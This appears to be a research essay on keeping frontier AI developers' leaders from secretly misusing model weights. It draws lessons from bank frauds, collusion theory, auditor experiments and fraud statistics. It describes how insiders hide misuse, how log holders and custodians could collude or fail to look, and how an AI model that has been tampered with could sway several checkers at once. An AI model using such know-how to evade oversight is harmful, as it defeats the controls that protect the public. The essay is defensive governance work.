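Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016, a bank chooses its own chief executive, finance chief, head of risk and other top managers, but a regulator must approve each of them. Before seeking approval, the bank checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and sets out in writing what the person will be responsible for. Depending on the post, the regulator is either the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, or the Financial Conduct Authority.

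The law gave the regulators three months to decide, and in July 2025 the government proposed cutting this to two. A regulator that intends to refuse must give written reasons and consider the reply. The bank or the candidate can then go to a tribunal that is independent of both sides.

Only the bank can put someone forward for a post, but the regulator can reject anyone it considers unfit. Regulators can also ban people from senior posts. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and the tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Staley had already left the bank in 2021. The process was thorough but far too slow to stop a misuse in progress.

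Regulators approve only a bank's most senior staff. The bank certifies other staff who could do serious harm, and must renew their certificates every year. An AI developer could seek outside approval for its keyholders and the people who control its logs, perhaps a few dozen people, and vet everyone else itself. This would avoid most of the delay of government clearances.

This process is weak for this purpose because the regulator considers only the people the bank nominates, and a test of honesty and competence doesn't measure willingness to refuse the boss. A chief executive could nominate five friends who are honest, competent and solvent. Requiring more nominees than seats would help. Suppose the chief executive from the earlier example had to nominate 15 of the 20 qualified employees, and the vetting body chose five of the nominees by lot. Even if the 15 included all four compliant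 employees, those four would have only a one in 13 chance of getting at least three seats.

### Rules that would limit abuse

Written criteria work best when they are specific and the company publishes them before any case arises. A phrase like "the national interest" could apply to anyone, as could "cultural fit" or "loss of confidence" at a company. The criteria should also list things that don't count against a person, such as refusing an approval, complaining to a regulator or disagreeing with management about safety. The custodian and the chief executive can suggest changes to the criteria, but neither should be able to make them alone, and no change should apply to a case already under way.

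The vetting body should state its reasons at the start and keep to them, because nobody can answer charges that change halfway through. Some evidence will be secret, particularly if it comes from an intelligence agency. In such cases, British courts use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the person affected, but cannot discuss it with them. This is imperfect because the advocate can't ask the person for an innocent explanation, but it offers more protection than Oppenheimer had at his 1954 security hearing, where his lawyer had no clearance and could not see the classified evidence.

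Vetting decisions need deadlines because a delay can deny someone access without anyone having to justify a refusal. A former Department of Homeland Security employee claimed that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case under *Egan*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). If the vetting body misses a deadline, a new candidate should stay out until it decides, but a suspended keyholder should get access back.

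American practice on appeals is better than the 2025 cases suggest. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 entitles people who lose their clearance to written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, including two from outside the security field. But the agency head appoints the panel and can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would reveal classified information. A developer should not give its chief executive either power. Courts can also order intelligence agencies to hear appeals. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court upheld an order to let officers dismissed over diversity work contest their dismissals.

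An appeal panel will hesitate to restore access if a mistake could mean losing the weights. Separating access from employment would make that decision easier. Egan and Lee lost their jobs because those jobs required a clearance. If a developer promised to move people who lose access to other work at the same pay, the panel could keep a keyholder it doubted away from the weights without ending a career. The chief executive would also have less to threaten keyholders with. The promise would cost the company some salaries, but only for the few dozen people whose refusal the arrangement depends on.

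## What does banking show about separating custody, records and oversight?

Banks separate duties by giving the steps of each trade to different departments. When this has failed, official inquiries have often explained how. No comparable body of evidence exists for AI developers.

### How a bank divides a trade

Suppose a trader buys €10 million of bonds from another bank. The trader agrees the price and enters the deal in the system, but should not be able to pay for the bonds or decide how they are recorded in the accounts. The back office asks the other bank to confirm the deal and then settles it, which means exchanging the money for the bonds. A custodian, which may be another department or firm, holds the bonds. Accountants value them at market prices and report the profit or loss. Staff also reconcile the records, checking that the bank's books match those of the custodian and the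 other bank.

To hide a loss, a trader would have to deceive or recruit people in several departments and explain why an outside firm's records differ. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, a British professional body, therefore recommends that traders and back-office staff report to different managers. Many banks also have a middle office, which helps traders record their deals and makes the first checks on those deals.

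### The three lines model

Large companies often organise these checks under the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the model as particularly popular in finance. Business units, such as trading desks, are the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and monitor the business units and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the other two lines' controls work, and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

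The auditors' direct access to the board matters because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. For example, if a chief risk officer told the board that a risk was low, the head of internal audit could warn the directors that the method behind that estimate was flawed.

Risk and compliance staff usually work under the same chief executive as the business units they challenge, so they don't count as a separate body here. Security staff at an AI developer challenge researchers in a similar way, but they also run the key services and collect the logs, so somebody else has to check that work.

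### Barings

The British merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore. He became general manager and head trader of the bank's futures business there in 1992 and also ran its back office, according to the Chancellor's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995). His authorized trading was supposed to make small, safe profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and used his control of the paperwork to hide the losses in a secret account.

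Nick Leeson's unauthorized trading at Barings lasted two and a half years. His losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million within two months. Closing his remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the fraud at the end of 1994.

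Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office. Management reportedly replied that there was too little work to justify splitting the job, and Barings did not make the change. According to The Independent, London also kept sending him money without matching his requests to any trades, and the total had reached £742 million by the collapse. The Independent also reported that on January 11, 1995, the Singapore exchange complained that Barings could not explain a $100 million shortfall in one account because Leeson was away. A working back office would have been able to explain the account without him.

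The official inquiry in London saw no need for a new system of regulation, but it made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, which supervised Barings. In response, according to its *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* (1996), the Bank tightened its procedure for exempting banks from limits on large exposures and extended its meetings with banks' internal auditors. It also planned to meet the chairs of banks' audit committees, but some banks asked for their executives to attend too, and the Bank agreed. A chair who suspected the chief executive would find it hard to say so with executives in the room.

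### Daiwa's New York branch

At the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, Toshihide Iguchi traded US Treasury bonds and headed the department that held securities for the bank and its customers. According to a Federal Reserve (1995) notice of charges, which relied partly on his written confession, he lost about $1.1 billion over 11 years, sold securities from the custody accounts to cover the losses, and falsified the records to show that the securities were still there. His control over both the securities and their records is equivalent to one person at an AI developer controlling both the model weights and the audit logs.

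Bank supervisors knew that Iguchi held both jobs. They criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later, and Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he had given up one. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the branch had probably never changed the reporting lines. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, admitted that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). Examiners had treated the dual role as poor practice without considering that it might be hiding the misuse of customers' property. They would probably have found the fraud if they had compared the branch's custody records with those of outside institutions.

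Iguchi confessed to his superiors in July 1995, but Daiwa did not tell the Federal Reserve until September 18. Prosecutors alleged that a managing director from Osaka had insisted on continuing the cover-up in the meantime, according to Time's *Booting Out the Bank*. The FDIC (1995), a US deposit insurance agency, testified that collusion had made a simple fraud harder to detect. Moving Iguchi out of the custody department would have stopped his thefts years earlier, but it would not have kept senior managers from hiding the loss once they knew.

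In November 1995 prosecutors indicted Daiwa and made it agree to shut down in the United States, Inter Press Service reported. Federal Reserve guidance issued in December 1996 advised all banks to keep people in sensitive jobs away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need the perpetrator's daily attention, so a replacement is likely to notice them. An AI developer could easily copy this rule for the people who run its key services and logs.

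### Madoff and the SEC's custody rule

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, managed money for thousands of clients. His own firm was responsible for making the trades, holding the shares and sending out the statements. It bought nothing for these clients and paid those who withdrew money with deposits from others. Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, though investigators believe it began earlier. When it collapsed in December 2008, clients had lost nearly $20 billion that they had paid in, and their statements showed balances of about $65 billion.

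The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff from 1992 onward. Its inspector general found that staff investigated more than once but never checked his supposed trades with an independent party.

Dividing the duties within Madoff's firm would have achieved little, because everyone there worked for him. In 2014 a jury convicted five of his employees of helping with the fraud. His clients needed a custodian that he did not control. The rules already required investment advisers to keep clients' assets with a "qualified custodian", which could be a bank or a registered broker (SEC, 2009). Madoff's firm was a registered broker, so it could act as its own custodian.

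The SEC changed its custody rule in December 2009, and the National Law Review describes the new version as inspired by the Madoff scandal. It has three main requirements, set out by the SEC (2010):

- An independent accountant must verify clients' assets in an unannounced examination every year.
- The custodian must send statements directly to clients, who can compare them with anything the adviser sends.
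- If the adviser or a related firm acts as custodian, an outside accountant, itself subject to inspection by the US audit regulator, must also report on the custodian's controls.

The rule lets advisers keep custody within the same group instead of using an independent custodian, but it makes doing so more expensive and subjects it to closer inspection. The SEC made some concessions after receiving more than 1,300 comment letters, most objecting to significant parts of its plan. Advisers who have custody only because they can deduct their own fees do not need the surprise examination. Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers* notes another exception for related custodians that operate independently.

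A regulator could treat AI developers the same way, letting them keep custody of their own weights if they accept surprise inspections and outside reports on their controls. This would meet less resistance than compulsory separation. But the richest developers could easily afford the inspections, and their models would be the most dangerous if misused.

### Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale had divided the duties that Barings and Daiwa combined. Jérôme Kerviel was a trader, while an operations division ran the middle and back offices, and the accounting and risk divisions made their own checks. Between 2005 and January 2008, he still built up hidden bets that cost the bank €4.9 billion.

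Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of its internal inspectors, explains how Kerviel hid his bets on the direction of share prices. For each bet, he recorded a fake trade in the opposite direction, so the system showed little risk. The inspectors found 947 such trades. He gave many of them start dates far in the future, because banks normally confirmed such trades with the other party only a few days before they began. He cancelled each one before anyone asked about it, then entered another.

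He also had to hide his profits, which reached about €1.5 billion in 2007 and would have exposed him. On March 1, 2007, for example, he recorded a fake purchase of 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and a fake sale of them at €53. The fictitious loss of €22.7 million cancelled out part of his real gains. He made other false adjustments during the month, because staff checked such entries only at month-end. In January 2008 he held bets worth €49 billion, and the bank lost €6.4 billion closing them.

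Most of the control staff followed their procedures correctly but rarely looked beyond them, and nobody had the job of reviewing cancelled trades, trades with delayed start dates or very large positions. When someone asked Kerviel about an anomaly, he lied, and on seven occasions he used a forged email to support the lie. He also varied his fake trades to avoid facing the same questioner too often. Each department therefore saw only a few anomalies and accepted his explanation for them.

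The bank missed many warnings. In April and May 2007 the middle office told two of the trader's superiors about accounting anomalies that he had explained inconsistently. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about his trading, including his purchase in two hours of 6,000 futures contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion. The staff handling the inquiry passed on his explanations after checking them only with his direct manager. Four times, another manager raised the trader's reluctance to take holidays but accepted his excuses. For two and a half months in early 2007 the trader had no direct manager.

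A middle-office assistant whose job included checking Kerviel's trades had entered almost 15% of the fake ones. The inspectors suspected collusion, but they could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. Kerviel stood trial alone, and a Paris court convicted him in 2010.

The bank's controls were also understaffed. Trading volumes doubled in a year while people were leaving the middle office, and the accounting firm PwC found that the control staff's resources did not match the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. France's Banking Commission fined the bank €4 million in 2008, and European supervisors issued guidelines on operational risk in trading in 2010. The bank introduced stronger controls, including biometric security, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*.

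An outside custodian and log holder could fail in the same way if they checked only what an AI developer chose to send them. Somebody would need to look for the developer's equivalent of cancelled trades, such as withdrawn export requests, permissions that lasted an hour, and log settings that someone changed and quickly restored. One person should also be responsible for comparing what the different bodies have noticed.

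These four cases cannot show how often separation works, because nobody writes an inquiry report about a fraud that a trader considered and abandoned. Schuett cites studies linking internal audit to better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies tend to have both. The cases do show that combining duties allowed Leeson and Iguchi to hide large losses for years, and that Kerviel had to work much harder to do the same.

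### Bringing internal audit to AI developers

Schuett argues that leading AI developers should set up an internal audit function like those at banks. None appeared to have one when he wrote. The auditors could hire outside hackers to test the company's security, and they could attend meetings and interview staff to check whether the company follows its own safety policy. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. Employees could safely describe secret work to them because the auditors belong to the company, and could trust them more easily than other departments because they do not answer to management.

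He concedes that audit slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also capture an audit team, because they often find informal ways to influence people who are independent on paper. He therefore wants outside auditors as well, and he expects the law may eventually have to require internal audit. Another difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and AI.

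The Barings case also shows that management can ignore an auditor who is right. An audit finding about weight custody or logs should therefore come with a deadline and a consequence. For example, if the company misses the deadline, an outside custodian could stop renewing permissions to run the model until the board has dealt with the problem.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of staffing such a function, including an in-house team and an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company well and can examine its secrets without taking them outside, but the public may feel that the company is checking itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's systems, needs access to its secrets, and may go easy on a client that also buys its consulting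 services. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The internal auditors, or even the chief audit executive alone, could hold the most sensitive evidence, while the specialists worked from answers the internal team had validated. This protects secrets but relies heavily on one employee. If management gained undue influence over that person, the specialists would be judging answers they could not check, much like the staff who questioned Kerviel.

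Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who cannot see technical evidence can give only limited assurance, and they suggest giving auditors monitored, time-limited access in secure rooms. An audit of who controls the weights and logs should be easier to arrange than an audit of the model itself, because the auditors would need approval records, the rules of the key services and the log settings, but not the weights. These documents could still help an attacker, so the secure room would be worthwhile, but the company would have little excuse for excluding outside specialists altogether.

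The frequency of audits matters too. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Leeson's losses quadrupled in two months. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding automated checks that run continuously on systems such as access controls and logging, although someone then has to audit those checks.

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice already have a reason to consider internal audit. The code requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the assessment.

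### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's auditor can check most entries against another firm's records. A custodian should have a record of any bonds a trader claims to own, and the other party to a trade should have a record of it. All four frauds lasted as long as they did because people failed to make this comparison or made it too late. An executive who runs a model inside the company deals with nobody outside it, so there are no outside records to check unless the company arranges for them, such as a log kept outside the company.

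Stealing model weights also leaves different traces from stealing bonds. When Iguchi sold a customer's bonds, an honest count would have shown they were missing. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place. An accountant making a surprise examination, like the one in the SEC's custody rule, would find every file present with the correct digital fingerprint. The examination could reveal tampering with the weights but not copying. To look for copying, an inspector would have to examine how weights could leave the developer, including export approvals, encrypted disks and network traffic.

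Banks can tolerate some slow controls because lost money can be replaced. Société Générale raised new capital and is still in business, the Dutch bank ING took over Barings, and a court-appointed trustee has recovered more than $14 billion for Madoff's clients. The controls in these cases took between two and a half years and several decades to expose the fraud. Controls that slow would be no use against the copying of weights, because no payment can reverse it.

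The rogue-trader cases also differ from the AI case in who is being checked. Leeson and Kerviel were deceiving their employers, whose leaders had good reason to want to catch them, even if large reported profits made those leaders less curious. At an AI developer, the leaders are among the people the checks are meant to restrain. Madoff is a closer precedent because he ran his own firm, but his fraud ended only because clients asked for more money than he had, and nothing similar would force a chief executive to reveal the secret use of a model.

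Finally, banks have supervisors with legal powers. British regulators can reject a bank's choice of senior managers, and American ones can demand a broker's records. After Daiwa reported its loss, the Federal Reserve and New York State ordered the branch to reduce its trading and report its positions every day. They gave it five days to hire an outside monitor acceptable to them, who would watch its custody business and send them weekly reports. The state would also appoint accountants to investigate, at Daiwa's expense. American AI developers have no supervisor with comparable powers over their weights and logs, so an internal auditor whose board ignores a warning has no obvious outside authority to report it to.

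These powers are of little use if the supervisor believes whatever the company says, as happened with Daiwa's reporting lines. According to Hansard, the Bank of England also gave Barings an informal exemption from a rule on large exposures and took almost two years to withdraw it. An inspector at an AI developer should therefore test the separation directly, for example by asking the people who control the weights to try to delete a harmless test entry from the log, and asking an executive to try to export a dummy file without the second body's approval. If either attempt succeeds, the company is not enforcing the separation.

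## When do separate bodies collude or come under one person's control?

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gives weight custody, the audit log and vetting to three bodies, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. A corrupt custodian can run the model and a corrupt log holder can hide the misuse, without help from the vetting body. The chance that both are corrupt is 0.25%, or one in 400, compared with 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, for all three.

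If there is also a 2% chance that one person controls all the appointments and fills every body with loyal people, the risk rises to 2.01% if misuse needs all three bodies and to about 2.2% if it needs two. Requiring a fourth body's help as well would lower the 2.01% only to 2.00%, while halving the 2% chance of shared control would lower it to 1.01%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers, the size of the smallest group that can do harm and what its members have in common matter more than the number of bodies.

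### Counting people instead of departments

A separation-of-duty policy can specify how large that smallest group must be. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines such a policy by the n permissions that a sensitive task needs and a number k between 2 and n. A system is safe under the policy if no group of fewer than k users together holds all n permissions.

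In one example, a company buys goods in four steps: placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorizing payment. Its policy requires at least three people for the whole task, and it spreads the permissions over five departments. Alice works in both the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorize payments. Bob works in both accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Together they hold all four permissions, so the company violates its own policy even though neither of them can both place an order and authorize payment.

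An AI developer could write the same kind of policy against secret use of an unguarded model. It might cover the permissions to approve the software, release the key and exempt a session from the log. If the custodian then lent an engineer to the log holder, fewer people could be needed for such use, even though the organisation chart stayed the same.

Li and colleagues proved that checking policies that require several people for a task is coNP-complete, which means no known method stays fast for every large system. The difficulty comes mainly from policies that require many people. With 100 staff and a policy that requires three people, a program would have to examine only 4,950 pairs, so a developer could run the check every night and send the result to its board.

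The check is reliable only if the list of permissions is accurate. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, but the power of appointment breaks that assumption. If a chief executive can replace the head of the log holder, the check should count the log holder's permissions as the chief executive's too. A program that read only the access lists would count three independent people even if one person controlled them all.

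### Why a checker might side with the person being checked

Separate bodies can make secret deals with each other even when no one person controls them all. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses such deals using a model with three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The factory's owner sees only the engineer's report. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the report.

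Secret deals between the worker and the engineer undermine this arrangement. Suppose the worker loses €100 if the engineer reports a fault. The worker will then pay up to €100 for a clean report, and any payment leaves the engineer better off. If the engineer can prove a fault by producing the part, the owner can outbid the worker by offering a reward of more than €100 for doing so. If nobody can check the report, as in the most extreme version of Tirole's model, it is worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

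At an AI developer, the principal is the board or the public, the agent is the company's leadership, and the supervisor is the custodian of the weights or the holder of the audit logs. A leader who wanted to use a model to seize power would have far more than €100 at stake, so the principal could hardly outbid that leader with rewards alone.

Tirole thinks bribes are seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Workers can repay a lenient foreman by not causing trouble. Defence contractors hire officials who once dealt with them, and can always justify the hire by citing the official's talent. A log reader who hopes to work for the developer could treat it leniently without anyone mentioning a job. Such understandings depend on trust that the other side will return the favour, so they form more easily in long relationships. Tirole's evidence is mostly anecdotal, including a sociologist's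 studies of French state organisations whose foremen covered for their workers.

People in authority can also collude against someone under them. Tirole gives the example of police and courts, which deal with each other for years but with each suspect only briefly. A chief executive and a vetting body could develop a similar understanding at the expense of a keyholder who refused a request.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not monitoring at all. A log holder who did this would be hard to catch, because there would be no false report to find. An outside reviewer would need to test whether the log holder was reading the log at all.

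### Why splitting the checker can help

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing a regulator's tasks and information between several regulators can make collusion easier to prevent, even if none of them is public-spirited. Suppose a firm has two secrets that would together cost it €100 if they came out. A single regulator who discovers both knows this and can demand nearly €100 for silence, so the state must offer the regulator about as much to report them.

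If each secret instead goes to a different regulator, neither regulator knows what the other has found or will report. Suppose hiding one secret is worth only €40 to the firm when the other comes out. A regulator who wants to be sure of a deal can then demand no more than €40, so the state can secure honest reports from both for about €80 instead of €100.

The result depends on regulators making only offers that the firm is certain to accept, though a bolder regulator might risk demanding more. It also depends on the regulators acting separately, since two who shared their findings and bargained together would be in the same position as a single regulator. Laffont and Martimort describe separation as a way for a government to commit itself against capture, which fits a developer whose current leaders are honest but cannot vouch for their successors.

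Splitting control between regulators can also make production less efficient. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), two regulators who act one after the other have this effect, though they also leave the firm with less profit from its private information. Martimort argues that multiple regulators exist because governments have limited ability to keep their commitments.

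### The Gujarat experiment

Few studies have tested these ideas by changing the rules for real checkers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did so with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

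The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The others came under four new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, against an average of about 24,000 that plants in the comparison group reported paying.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
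- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator could close plants and often penalised violations.

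Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant could neither choose nor pay them, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the result. For an AI developer, this suggests that vetting audit log reviewers for honesty may achieve less than changing who pays them.

The researchers introduced the rules together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat readings, the plant could offset the higher fee with a bribe. Two years is also too short to tell whether auditors and plants would eventually have found new ways to collude.

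Checking a log reader would be easier in one respect, since pollution changes from day to day but a second reader could review the same log entries months later. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an executive's questions to a model were improper, while two chemists measuring the same smoke should get similar numbers. Basing reviewers' fees on how often they agree could teach them to guess each other's opinions. An outside body could avoid this problem by planting a few fake sessions of obvious misuse each year and counting how many the log reader reported. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for this kind of test, in which a principal secretly changes something and sees whether the supervisor reports it.

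### What fraud investigators have found

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, which the association's members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people took part in 18%, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000.

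Collusion may increase losses because colleagues can bypass controls together, as the report suggests, but large schemes may also need more people. The cases include only frauds that someone discovered and a member chose to submit, so they are not a random sample. Still, nearly half involved more than one person. If dishonest employees found each other only by coincidence, collusion would probably be much rarer than fraud by individuals. People recruit accomplices, so the opening example is too optimistic in treating the 5% chances as independent.

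Many accomplices came from outside the company. Vendors made up 29% of the other participants and customers 11%. The median loss was $372,000 when customers took part and $240,000 when vendors did, compared with $200,000 when only other employees did. A body outside the developer can therefore still collude, particularly if it also does business with the developer.

Owners and executives caused median losses more than nine times those of ordinary employees. The main weakness was an override of existing controls in 20% of their cases and a poor example from the leadership in another 20%. Employers dismissed 52% of these executives, compared with 75% of ordinary employees, and 12% of the executives received no punishment. An investigator who reports to the chief executive would have good reason to expect similar leniency toward executives.

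Vetting would have caught few of the perpetrators. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying.

### Cheating among missile officers

In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests. These officers work in pairs so that nobody can launch a missile alone, and the Air Force screens them for reliability. They took the tests every month and needed at least 90% to pass, according to *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force* (Raatz, 2014).

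The investigation implicated 91 officers, according to the Observer-Reporter. The base had roughly 190, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Some of the 91 had shared or received answers, while others had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Two officers picked at random would have had a 23% chance of both being among the 91, about 90 times the 0.25% chance that both bodies are corrupt in the opening example.

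Nobody who knew about the cheating exposed it. It came out when agents investigating drug use found test material on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The official report said the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden (Newstalk KGVO, *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*).

The officers shared a motive because their promotions depended partly on their test scores. The report found that leaders had pressed for high marks while tacitly condoning some rule-bending. According to PBS, the same operations group commanded all three missile squadrons and the support squadron that tested and evaluated their crews. The support squadron was therefore not meaningfully separate from the squadrons it tested. The Air Force found that no commander had taken part, but it removed nine for poor oversight, and the head of the missile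 wing resigned.

Nothing suggests that any of these officers would have helped to launch a missile, which is far more serious than copying test answers, so the case is more relevant to small favours. Keyholders at an AI developer who approved each other's requests without reading them would feel that they were saving time, and newcomers would learn the habit from them. If someone then made a dangerous request, the second keyholder might approve it without reading it.

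### When another guard adds another risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US ordered nuclear power stations to strengthen their security. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note on the designer Don Norman's website, endorses and extends these reasons.

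One of Sagan's reasons is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a guard who works for the thieves could disable the other defences. If each guard has a 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of having at least one is about 10% in a force of ten and about 18% in a force of 20. Sagan's other reasons are that guards may make less effort because they rely on each other, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

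All three could affect an AI developer. A custodian might approve a doubtful request, assuming the log holder would catch any misuse, while the log holder assumed the custodian had already refused anything improper. Executives who trusted both might let more employees run unguarded models.

The risk from an extra insider depends on what the new body receives, which is another reason to give it only key parts, hashes or encrypted copies when these are enough for its job.

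Sagan warns about design, but his argument does not establish that fewer guards are better. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the argument is a reason to think carefully about numbers, but does not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan acknowledged this.

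Engineers already protect equipment against common-mode error by buying from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one maker's device doesn't expose the traffic. Using approvers with different employers would give similar protection.

AI could create a new kind of common-mode error. Davidson and colleagues warn that a whole workforce of AI systems could derive from a few compromised ones. If the custodian, the log holder and the vetting body all used the developer's own model to screen requests, read entries and assess candidates, someone who had tampered with that model would influence all three without bribing anyone. The bodies would be safer using models from different developers, even if some were slightly worse.

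### What the remedies cost

The ACFE report compares median losses and durations at organisations that had a particular control with those at organisations that did not:

| Control | Median loss with it | Without it | Median duration with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
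| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

These are correlations. Companies that rotate their staff probably have other good controls too, so the figures may exaggerate what rotation achieves.

**Rotation** gives people less time to exchange favours, which follows from Tirole's point about long relationships. Rotation alone failed in Gujarat, where plants could replace one lenient auditor with another every three years. It also gives more people access. If a custodian with five keyholders replaces all of them every year, 25 people will have held keys after five years. If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises from about 5% with five keyholders to about 22% with 25. Refreshing the shares of the key makes old ones useless, but former keyholders still know the procedures and the people.

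Rotating staff can break the separation it is meant to protect. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the right to order, and then moves to a job in which he authorizes payments. He can now approve payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. At an AI developer, an employee who requested an export of the weights and then moved to the log holder could review that export. To prevent this, the developer would have to finish or reassign every open case before anyone moved.

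**Random assignment** makes it harder for colluding staff to handle the same request. Suppose each export needs approval from two of ten people, and two of the ten are secretly working together. If approvers can volunteer, the two can approve an export together. If a computer picks the approvers at random, the chance that it picks both of them is one in 45. But if they can withdraw and resubmit the request, they have about a 64% chance of being picked together at least once in 45 attempts. Resubmitted requests should therefore go back to the original approvers.

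Assigning whole organisations at random is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but probably few organisations could review the internal use of a leading AI model. If there were only three candidates, a developer could still try to win favour with all of them. Reviewers who moved from one developer to another would also carry secrets between competitors, and each new reviewer would need months to learn the systems.

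**Rewards for reporting** are meant to encourage tips, which exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's data, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. Only 14% of the organisations offered rewards, and their losses were 7% lower than those of organisations that didn't. Losses were 33% lower at organisations with a hotline than at those without one, so an easy and safe way to report may matter more than a reward.

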